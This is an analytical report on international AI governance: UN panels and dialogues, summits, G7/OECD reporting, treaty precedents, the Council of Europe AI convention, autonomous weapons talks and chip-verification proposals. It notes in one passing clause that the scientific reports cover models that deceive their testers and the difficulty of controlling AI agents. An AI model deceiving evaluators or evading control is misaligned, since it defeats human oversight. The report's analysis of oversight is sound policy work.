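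Some Chinese experts share this concern. According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University objects to leaving AI governance to a "closed club" of technologically advanced countries and wants the Global South to take part. Her government has proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation while also holding bilateral talks with Washington. Cai also insists that China will not accept risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States defines alone. Any third country could make the same objection to rules written only by China and the United States.

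Excluding other countries matters most for agreements that depend on their cooperation. The United States and China can set up a communication line between their capitals on their own, but they need help to keep dangerous models from non-state actors, who can download published weights and operate from anywhere. An agreement on human control of nuclear weapons falls in between. A promise by two of the nine nuclear-armed states reduces the danger, but an automated launch by a third could still start a war.

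One solution is for the two governments to agree first and invite others to join. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the partial test ban of 1963 among themselves, and more than 100 states then signed it. France and China, which had their own nuclear programmes, refused. States left out of the negotiations may therefore stay out of the agreement, especially if it would constrain their plans. This obstacle is smaller for AI incidents, since a common definition and a list of contacts would not limit anyone's programme. If American and Chinese officials settled both early in 2027, they could offer them to the governments preparing the Geneva summit in time for those governments to ask for changes.

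## The United Nations and other intergovernmental bodies

Every state has a seat at the United Nations, so governments can turn to it if they object to AI rules written by two superpowers or to summits whose hosts choose the guests. Since 2025 the UN has had two bodies devoted to AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together for up to two days a year. Governments agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact, a legally non-binding agreement on digital policy adopted in September 2024.

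### What the panel and the Dialogue may do

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities*, which sets the rules for both bodies. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and publish one summary report a year, plus briefs on particular subjects when they think it necessary. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who had announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

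The UN Secretary-General publishes an open call for panel members with selection criteria, and governments may nominate people. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General then recommends 40 people, none of them UN employees and no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation, and the General Assembly appoints them. António Guterres picked the first 40 from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies reviewed them, according to Inquirer Plus, the digital edition of a Philippine newspaper.

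The American delegate objected to the panel, complaining of the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen its members and saying the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The first complaint has some basis, because the Assembly received exactly as many names as there were seats, so UN officials had already made nearly all the choices. The second is weaker, because the panel has no authority over anyone and may not prescribe policy. Its members, two of whom are American and two Chinese, promise not to take instructions from any government.

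The Dialogue is held alongside another UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments and other participants can discuss subjects including safety, human rights and open-source software, but the resolution does not call for any agreement at the meeting. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write a non-binding summary in their own name.

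Neither body may deal with military AI, so neither can take up human control of nuclear weapons, which American and Chinese leaders have discussed. The panel left out even the military aspects of misusing chemical and biological technologies, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

Both bodies are also short of money, and their futures are uncertain. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and encouraged donations. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, contributed to the panel's work, and its secretariat acknowledges that it could not have managed without them. Governments may reconsider both mandates when they review the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

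### The first Dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, drew more governments than any AI summit has. Guterres, Bengio and Ressa all spoke there. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists delegations from 163 countries, compared with about 118 at the New Delhi summit. Other counts are higher. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries, and Brookings reports that all 193 member states took part, though that seems to be the number entitled to attend. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers.

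Guterres set out four priorities, which were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a sustainable development think tank. "Capacity" here means the skills, computing power and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. He also proposed a pledge on children's safety and wanted all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. He again called for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject outside the Dialogue's mandate.

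The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of "emerging convergence", according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds promise for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access;
- closing the divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills requires sustained investment and cooperation;
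- governments must consider human rights, and especially children's safety, throughout an AI system's life;
- nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to meet.

Few governments would dispute any of this. The harder disagreement was over whether capacity or safety should come first, and it was already visible in the consultations before the meeting. Red lines, one of Guterres's priorities, are not among the four areas. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, campaigners had asked the co-chairs to include bans on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force and AI that adds to the threat from weapons of mass destruction. Some governments already use several of these technologies, so the bans were unlikely to appear in a summary meant to record common ground.

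The American government took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke in favour of adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Five months earlier, Michael Kratsios, who directs that office, had led the American delegation to New Delhi. For the EU, Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

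The format left little room for bargaining. Before the meeting, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) urged the organisers not to fill two days with scripted national statements. Three-minute statements from 163 delegations would take more than eight hours. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, which links national parliaments, expected smaller breakout discussions (*Geneva AI Governance Week*, 2026), but Brookings describes plenary sessions on all four themes. The organisers set aside 90 minutes at the end for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", according to the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

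Participants at a private discussion that Brookings held in late July disagreed about the result of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Several saw it as the first real chance for governments of poorer countries to shape global AI governance, while others found the talk there abstract. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, similarly call the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when countries have fewer ways to cooperate. That may be reason enough to hold it, but it sets a low bar for what the meeting should produce.

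The next session, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, could produce the first text from the Dialogue that governments themselves have agreed. Its co-chairs are the UN ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. The General Assembly asked them to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, a task their predecessors did not have. Governments would take that text into their review of the Global Digital Compact, although the Assembly did not ask for it to be binding.

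### What the panel found

The panel first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write its report. It did so over one three-day meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Its main finding is that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share.

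The panel also reported that AI development is concentrated. Organisations based in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91 per cent of the notable models. Citing UN Trade and Development, the panel added that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major AI governance discussions.

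Much of the report concerns harms that do not depend on frontier AI capabilities. Machine translation into or from Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel members think nobody should use AI where mistakes are dangerous until it has been adapted and tested for the local language. A health ministry could follow this advice even if it could not inspect a frontier model.

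Some of the panel's explanations go further than its evidence. One study found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel treats the contrast as evidence that national institutions change AI's effects, but differences in the workers, jobs or periods studied could also explain it. Elsewhere the panel is more cautious, saying that nobody can yet draw firm conclusions about jobs, productivity or how far AI helps people make biological weapons.

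"The science is here," Guterres said at the launch, according to UN News, and he told governments not to wait. The panel could not tell governments what to do, and its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Still, the members came close to a recommendation in one passage, where they called the AI summits and other venues, such as the OECD and the network of safety institutes, "thematic, partial and ad hoc". They wanted more sustained talks between frontier developers, governments and scientists, and named a UN platform as a promising place for them. They may be right, but a UN panel is not neutral on whether the UN should host these talks.

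### Two scientific reports

Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Both review research without recommending policy. They differ mainly in who gives them their mandate, who writes their reports and what they cover.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate | Governments at the Bletchley Park summit | UN General Assembly |
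| Authors | Writers whom Bengio chooses | 40 members whom the Assembly appoints |
| Role of governments | 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominate advisers | Nominate candidates, vote on the list, hear the panel twice a year at most |
| Staff | Mostly Britain's AI Security Institute | UN technology office, with drafting help from the UN University |
| Subject | Emerging risks at the frontier of AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts, except military ones |

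The UN panel is much more representative, with eight members from Africa and four from Latin America and the Caribbean, regions almost absent among the safety report's writers. But the safety report's chair can settle a disagreement quickly, whereas the UN report is based on a "broad consensus" among 40 people from different fields, none of whom has to endorse every point.

Both groups claim independence, but both depend on outside support. One government pays for most of the safety report's staff and could stop. The panel relies on donors and on a UN office whose standing would rise if governments gave the UN a larger role in AI. The title of a July article by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues, listed by Brookings, denies that the panel's first report establishes its independence. The panel's members promise not to take instructions, and the drafting staff answer to the panel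 on content. Publishing the members' conflicts of interest would be a more useful safeguard. The General Assembly requires members to keep their disclosures up to date and requires donations to be public, but it does not require the disclosures to be public.

The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* complement each other on most subjects. The safety report now leaves bias, privacy and the environment to the panel, which has planned briefs on the environment and child safety. They duplicate each other on frontier risk, where both cover models that deceive their testers, AI that helps people make biological weapons and the difficulty of controlling AI agents. The panel also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* several times, so a warning that appears in both reports does not represent two independent opinions.

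This duplication is useful because the American government declined to back the safety report and many governments had no adviser on it. Those governments can treat the UN report as partly their own. The safety report remains the better source for a company or safety institute that wants technical detail.

### The G7 and the OECD

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began its Hiroshima process on advanced AI in 2023 under Japan's presidency, naming it after the city where the leaders met that year. Its main product was a voluntary code of conduct for developers. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, started a reporting scheme for the code. Companies answer the same questions about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers.

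A summit host cannot easily run a reporting scheme like the OECD's, because someone has to ask the same questions each year and keep the answers in one place. After the Seoul summit, METR and other outsiders had to find out for themselves which companies had published safety frameworks. The OECD's scheme has a weakness too, since it depends on what companies choose to write about themselves, and a company can file a full report about a poor safety programme.

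G7 ministers updated the scheme in May 2026 to draw on additional sources of data. The leaders met a month later at Évian, in France, and according to Brookings, none of their texts mentioned the Hiroshima process. They adopted nine declarations. One, on protecting children online, called for chatbots that suit the user's age, joint action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and rules that work across borders instead of separate national ones. France also invited executives from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral to a working lunch with the leaders, much as it had put such executives on stage at the Paris summit.

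Like the AI summit series, the G7 has no permanent secretariat, and each year a new presidency brings new interests. But its membership is fixed, and its members' legal systems are similar enough for them to plan compatible laws on subjects such as child safety. They also gave their reporting scheme to the OECD, which has permanent staff, so it did not depend on the attention of leaders at the Évian summit. The AI summit hosts could also give their commitments to an organisation with staff, although China does not belong to the OECD and would probably want a different one.

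### China's organisation and its American counterpart

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, at the Shanghai conference where China also released its Global AI Governance Action Plan. Xi Jinping promoted the proposed organization later that year at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions. A year after Li's proposal, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish the organization, and its headquarters were planned for Shanghai. The Chinese government presents it as a way to help countries build their own AI industries and narrow the "intelligence gap".

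A permanent organisation could do things that a summit cannot, such as run training programmes for years or fund and maintain computing centres. But experts at the Brookings discussion doubted that this one had made clear commitments. They noted that few of the signatories were high-level and that it had no Western members and few African ones, which is a problem for an organisation that offers help to poorer countries. They also thought that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing models with published weights than through diplomacy.

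The American government has its own group, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after a second meeting in June 2026, where the United States and 34 other countries also endorsed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. Participants at the Brookings discussion questioned what members gain, since the initiative has no public roadmap. Many members were seeking reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. Several participants also worried that the Chinese and American groups together would make AI governance look like a choice between two camps.

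### Feeders, rivals or duplicates

In 2023, according to Natorski, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos counted 47 proposals for AI institutions and sorted them by function, such as building scientific agreement, building political agreement, coordinating rules, enforcing them, responding to emergencies, doing joint research and sharing AI's benefits. Existing bodies concentrate on a few of these functions. Two groups write global scientific reports, and the summits, the UN, the G7 and the Chinese organisation all seek political agreement. None of them can enforce rules on frontier developers or has a team to respond to AI emergencies.

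One view is that the summits and the UN divide the work sensibly. A summit host can settle something quickly with a few governments and companies, then let the UN spread it to everyone else. The scientific reports are the best evidence for this. By the time the UN panel met in 2026, its co-chair had already led two full editions of the safety report, which came out of the first summit. Without that experience, the panel would have struggled to produce a report in three months. Participants at the Brookings discussion said the two reports had brought different forums closer together on AI's risks. They also said the safety report's risk categories now appear in Chinese AI law, but they spoke anonymously and the published account names no law.

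A UN advisory body on AI, which Guterres had appointed in October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley Park summit, proposed both the panel and the Dialogue in 2024. The idea did not come from the summits, but they provided a working example and an experienced chair.

Others see the summits as rivals that take attention and money from the UN. Their best evidence is that Washington sent a senior official, Kratsios, to New Delhi but an adviser to Geneva. But the American government opposes giving the UN authority over AI, and there is no reason to think it would have sent Kratsios to Geneva if the New Delhi summit had not taken place. More governments attended the Dialogue than any summit. At the Paris summit, 60 signatories renewed their support for the panel and the Dialogue before either existed. Guterres then presented both at the New Delhi summit, where he said that a few rich countries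 or billionaires should not decide AI's future, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026).

The case that the summits and the Global Dialogue duplicate each other has become stronger with time. In New Delhi governments endorsed a text about access to AI, skills and development, with nothing on frontier risk. Less than five months later, the Dialogue's co-chairs reported agreement on much the same subjects. The UN also duplicates its own work. A year before the Global Dialogue, its telecommunications agency, the ITU, held a governance meeting in Geneva with participants from around 170 countries, which produced the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025). One co-chair was Anne Bouverot, who had led France's preparations for the Paris summit, and the other was an official from the United Arab Emirates, which will host the 2028 summit. In July 2026 the ITU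 also launched a commission that brings presidents together with the heads of AI companies.

The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) reports that diplomats meeting in New York in February 2026 warned against repeating the work of other forums. Such duplication burdens poorer countries most, because a foreign ministry with two officials for all digital questions cannot send them to a summit, a UN dialogue and a Shanghai conference and also have them read the drafts for each. Wealthy governments can attend all of these meetings and choose the venue that suits them.

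The record of 2025 and 2026 therefore suggests that the summits supply the UN with scientific evidence, but that most of their political agenda duplicates its work. There is little sign that they draw attention away from the UN. The summits had a clearer purpose in 2023 and 2024, when governments and companies made promises about frontier AI that no UN body was discussing. The hosts later turned to development and access, where the UN represents more countries and has a better claim to speak for them.

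One participant at the Brookings discussion thought the UN would do best to coordinate existing institutions without creating new ones. That role would suit the second Dialogue, which ends about seven weeks before the Geneva summit opens on 21 June 2027. Governments could settle their common understandings on access and capacity in New York in May and leave them out of the summit's declaration. The Swiss hosts could then use the summit for subjects that a meeting of 163 delegations handles badly, such as which companies will let outsiders test their models and by when. For this to work, the Swiss would have to start coordinating with Williams and Cha early in 2027, before either group has a full draft to defend.

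## How declarations could become binding treaties

By the end of June 2027 governments should have two new texts on AI, the common understandings from the UN session in New York and the declaration of the Geneva summit. Neither is likely to create legal duties. Governments have moved from general texts and voluntary promises to binding rules before, in different ways for the ozone layer, landmines and nuclear material.

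### The ozone layer: general aims, then specific cuts

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the high-altitude ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments could not agree to cut production, so in the Vienna Convention of 1985 they promised little more than to cooperate on research and exchange information. They also agreed on a procedure for adding protocols, further treaties that build on the main one. Two months later British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, 24 governments and the European Economic Community promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Three years later the parties decided to end that use entirely.

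Drafters of AI rules might copy two features of the Montreal Protocol. Its parties can vote to speed up the cuts for a listed chemical, and the new schedule binds all of them without further ratification. The parties also had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. Every UN member eventually joined the protocol.

Governments tried the same method on climate change, adopting a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the United States never ratified the protocol. A framework convention gives governments a forum for further negotiation, but they may still fail to agree on anything specific.

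### Landmines: leaving the usual forum

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, and when they revised the rules on landmines in May 1996, they could agree only on tighter restrictions. That October, Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Austria wrote the first draft, and delegates at the final talks in Oslo could decide by a two-thirds vote. The United States joined those talks, failed to win the exceptions it wanted and did not sign. That December, 122 governments signed the ban, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation.

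China, India and Russia also stayed out. The ban still affected countries that never joined, because the open trade in anti-personnel mines almost ended. The parties destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they wanted the option of using mines again. Governments that agree among themselves can move quickly, but their agreement is most secure when they don't expect to need the weapon.

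### Nuclear security: pressing governments to ratify

In April 2010 Barack Obama hosted 46 other countries in Washington to discuss how to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Three more Nuclear Security Summits followed, in Seoul, The Hague and Washington again, the last in 2016. Like the AI summits, they had no founding treaty or secretariat, and their declarations were non-binding. But diplomats expected each leader to bring a national promise, called a "house gift", and smaller groups of governments made joint promises called "gift baskets".

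Many of the gifts countries brought to the nuclear security summits were promises to ratify an existing treaty amendment. In 2005 governments had agreed to extend a convention on guarding nuclear material during international transport to cover material stored or used inside a country. Two thirds of the parties had to ratify the change, and most had not done so when the first summit met. The amendment entered into force on 8 May 2016, five weeks after the last summit. The United States ratified only in 2015, although it had hosted the first summit and urged other countries to ratify.

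Some of those ratifications would have come anyway, but having to report progress every two years gave leaders a reason to get neglected bills through parliament. Diplomats could also name the governments that had not done so. The leaders passed their unfinished work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and other organisations with staff. A summit can speed up ratification in this way only if governments have already negotiated a treaty.

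### What AI has in common with these cases

| Condition | CFCs | Anti-personnel mines | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few producers | Yes, a small number of chemical companies | No, dozens of countries made them | Yes, but outsiders can copy published models |
| Agreed science | Strong but incomplete in 1987 | No serious dispute about the injuries | Experts disagree about the size and timing of the risks |
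| Verification | National reports, plus measurements of the air | Inspection of stocks; use leaves casualties | Data centres are visible, but what they compute is not |
| Low cost of compliance | Yes, substitutes were in sight | Yes for most armies | Low for reporting accidents, very high for a pause |

The strongest reason to think AI could be governed by treaty is that few companies produce it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) estimates that international rules could focus on five to ten of the biggest companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain are carried out by only one to three companies, whereas each sensitive item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Belfield accepts that the argument depends on progress continuing to require more computing power. Better algorithms,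 or training spread over many sites, would weaken it. Fast imitation also weakens it, since by May 2026 the best models with published weights were at most a year behind the closed ones.

Verification is harder. Scientists can detect CFCs in the air, and in 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas, which they later traced largely to eastern China. No comparable measurement would reveal a secret training run, so Belfield proposes tracking advanced chips by giving each one a unique identity, keeping a register of owners and carrying out random audits. If a country registered a million chips and secretly moved 1 per cent of them, an inspector who asked to see 300 chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, because the chance that all 300 were present would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent.

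Inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing just by counting them. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to random chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the inspector learns nothing else about the company's work. This is still a research idea, and inspectors would also need permission to enter data centres that governments increasingly treat as strategic assets.

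Governments can sign a binding treaty without full scientific agreement, as they did with the Montreal Protocol before researchers had fully explained the Antarctic ozone losses. Those negotiators had an agreed unit, tonnes of each chemical, in which to write the limits. AI negotiators have no agreed unit for danger. Ministers in Seoul planned to identify thresholds for severe risk but never published them. The computing power used in training is easy to count, and American and European officials have used it as a trigger for closer scrutiny, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

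How much an AI treaty would cost developers depends on what it requires. Chemical companies could hope to sell replacements for CFCs, but a developer that stops training has no similar replacement to sell. A duty to report serious accidents or register large training runs would cost far less, so governments could more plausibly begin there.

### How Europe negotiated the first AI treaty

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is the nearest equivalent to the Vienna Convention on ozone. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructs the negotiation from documents and interviews for the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin. The Council of Europe set up a preparatory committee in September 2019, which by December 2020 had written a feasibility study recommending a binding treaty. A second committee took over in 2022 to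 negotiate the text. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss official who is now helping to prepare the Geneva summit, chaired it.

Only the 46 member states could vote, but Hoxtell found that the European Commission and the United States, an observer, dominated the talks. The EU was still writing its own AI Act, so the Commission deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022. Serious bargaining started in spring 2023, after more than three years of preparation, and ended in March 2024.

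Negotiators disagreed most about private companies. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover them unless a country opted out. Because Congress had passed no general AI law, American officials could accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies working on their behalf. Britain, Canada and Japan supported the American position, and the treaty largely follows it. A country that joins must apply the rules to its public authorities and their contractors, but it chooses how to deal with all other companies.

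The two sides swapped positions on national security. The American government wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU governments insisted on keeping control of national security, and the Commission had no authority to negotiate about it. The final text exempts national security activities, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. It also excludes national defence and most research and development.

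Sixty-eight representatives from civil society, universities and companies could attend the plenary meetings but not the drafting sessions, whose papers were confidential. Campaigners still got a duty to assess effects on human rights into the treaty. According to Hoxtell, companies said little because they saw early on that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them.

### What the convention requires

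The text that the Council of the EU circulated defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Parties must make sure that the use of such systems respects seven principles, including equality, privacy, accountability and reliability. They must also assess risks, and their authorities should be able to ban or suspend particular uses.

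The convention gives procedural protections to people significantly affected by an AI system. If a welfare office uses software to flag suspected fraud, for example, a claimant should be able to find out about the system and challenge the decision before a competent authority. The convention obliges governments to apply their existing human rights commitments to AI and creates no new human rights. That obligation gives judges a firmer basis for a ruling but does little about a company that trains a dangerous model.

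The Council of Europe also offers HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing risks that it developed with the Alan Turing Institute. About 100 people from 30 countries attended a training session on it in June 2025. Governments can use it without signing the treaty, and small administrations with no experience regulating AI may find it more useful than the legal text.

### Signatures, ratifications and the summits

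By late October 2026 only the European Union had ratified the convention, which needs four more ratifications to take effect. Albania, the latest of its 21 signatories, signed in June, according to the Dutch treaty database on Overheid.nl. Portfolio explains that the EU could go first because its AI Act already implements most of the convention's duties, and that other governments hesitate when competitors do not accept similar duties.

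No EU member state has signed in its own name, because the Union signed for all 27. Unless one of them also signs, the three ratifications still needed from Council of Europe members must come from a group of 15, which includes Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine but also Andorra and San Marino. Four small states, such as Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino, could therefore supply all the missing ratifications and bring the treaty into force without affecting any frontier developer outside the EU's reach.

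Hoxtell thinks the convention is likely to enter into force, but that the Trump administration is highly unlikely to ratify it. In his view, one good reason to ratify early is that the first parties will write the rules of procedure for the Conference of the Parties. The Conference may also be able to adopt protocols, so it could in principle add a binding text on frontier AI to this treaty, as the Montreal Protocol was added to the Vienna Convention.

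China took no part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI treaty. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024) warned that a regional organisation cannot match the legitimacy of the United Nations and may struggle to attract states beyond Europe and North America. Two years later, the only signatories from outside those regions and the Council of Europe's membership were Israel, Japan and Uruguay.

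The AI summits had almost nothing to do with the origin of the Council of Europe's AI convention. The Council had been working on it for four years when governments met at Bletchley Park, and Hoxtell's list of milestones from 2019 to 2025 includes no summit. The Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Canada and Japan signed at a ceremony on the margins of the Paris summit. Both had taken part in the talks for years, so they would probably have signed elsewhere without the summit.

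According to the Council of Europe, the ceremony took place just before a side event on African engagement in AI governance, yet no African state had signed by October 2026. Nobody signed during the New Delhi summit.

The Geneva summit could encourage countries to ratify this convention, as the Nuclear Security Summits did for the 2005 amendment. The Swiss hosts could invite every signatory to arrive with a ratification or a date for one, which would require no new negotiation. Switzerland would be in an awkward position, however, because its own parliament is unlikely to finish the process before June. It signed the convention in March 2025, but its government planned to publish the necessary changes to Swiss law for consultation only by the end of 2026.

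### Military AI: three summits and several resolutions

The convention and the AI summit series leave out defence, and governments discuss military AI at a separate series of summits on its responsible use. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before the Bletchley Park summit. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding "call to action", while Russia did not attend. A similar number endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in September 2024, but China refused. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. Kenya will host the fourth summit on 14 and 15 April 2027.

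Support for the military declarations has fallen as their content has grown more specific, while vaguer texts from the civilian summits drew more signatures. The sample is small, and the change of government in Washington would explain the American refusal equally well.

These summits contributed to work at the United Nations. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two, sponsored a General Assembly resolution on military AI in December 2024. It affirmed that international law applies to such systems and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Austria led a separate effort on autonomous weapons, beginning with a resolution that 152 states supported in December 2023. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in the Assembly's First Committee to negotiate an instrument, according to the Red Cross statement in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*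 (News, 2026). Such resolutions do not bind states, but the votes show how many governments say they want rules.

### Where the talks on autonomous weapons stand

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval. Its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A drone is not autonomous in this sense if a remote pilot chooses each target. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

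The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, requiring commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Governments have debated whether to add specific rules for more than a decade within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). At the convention's 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States and others blocked binding limits, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* ("International community fails to outlaw so-called killer robots"). A representative of the campaign Stop Killer Robots called the forum a dead end and suggested that willing states should agree first and then pressure the others, as they had largely done with landmines.

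By the next review conference, in Geneva in November 2026, government experts had agreed on the elements of a possible text but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a report by the Afghan news agency Khaama Press that draws on Reuters. Because the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, a single objection would have been enough to block the plan.

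Early on 21 November the delegates settled for two more years of expert work. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the experts will "develop" an instrument because some delegates objected to the word "negotiate". The experts will also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Both descriptions are fair. The parties now have a task and a deadline that they lacked before, but the governments that refused to negotiate a treaty in 2026 can refuse to adopt one in 2028.

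In the same week, Trump and Xi reached their unpublished understanding in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions, while American diplomats in Geneva resisted a mandate for binding rules on much the same subject. The two positions are compatible if the administration accepts the principle but wants to decide for itself what "involved" means.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. Supporters could write such a treaty outside the CCW, either at the General Assembly or in a conference of their own, but the main military powers would not join at first. Anti-personnel mines were cheap and of limited use to most armies, whereas autonomy may determine whether a drone still works when an enemy jams its radio link, so armies that depend on autonomy will probably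 be harder to shame.

### Proposals for a treaty on frontier AI

Belfield proposes two institutions modelled on nuclear law. One is an International AI Agency, which, like the IAEA, would help countries use AI and check that national regulators enforce common safeguards. It could grow out of the safety institutes, which would run joint tests, and the summits, where governments would agree on the safeguards. Trial inspections of data centres would come last. The institutes have run some joint tests, but the summits stopped working on thresholds after Seoul, so the agency would now have little to enforce.

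The other institution is a "Secure Chips Agreement", comparable to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, this would put countries that stayed out at a disadvantage. The agreement might appeal to China, which could regain access to chips by accepting inspections, but the American government would probably dislike having to supply its main rival once China was certified. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the final stage of his separate plan for an American-led AI project, which suggests that he does not expect an early agreement either.

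The European Parliament's November resolution also used the nuclear comparison, which has a serious limit. Uranium enrichment leaves physical material that inspectors can weigh, while someone can copy a trained model onto a few hard drives. Chip controls can restrict who trains new models, but they cannot retrieve copies of existing ones.

### Whether Geneva should open treaty talks

No government is publicly known to have proposed that the Geneva summit open treaty negotiations. The closest proposal comes from Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, who has called for an international basis for handling extreme risks. In his Inside IT column, he insists that this summit must make the difference, "not the next or the one after", because AI systems now improve within weeks and months. He also wants Switzerland's national cybersecurity test centre to examine AI models, as the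 country's Spiez laboratory examines chemical and biological agents.

The European convention on AI took four years and eight months to get from its first committee to an adopted text. At that pace, talks that began in June 2027 would produce a treaty in early 2032, before any ratifications. Hoxtell describes the underlying problem as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, nobody knows its effects well enough to regulate it, and by the time they do, companies and users depend on it and it is hard to change.

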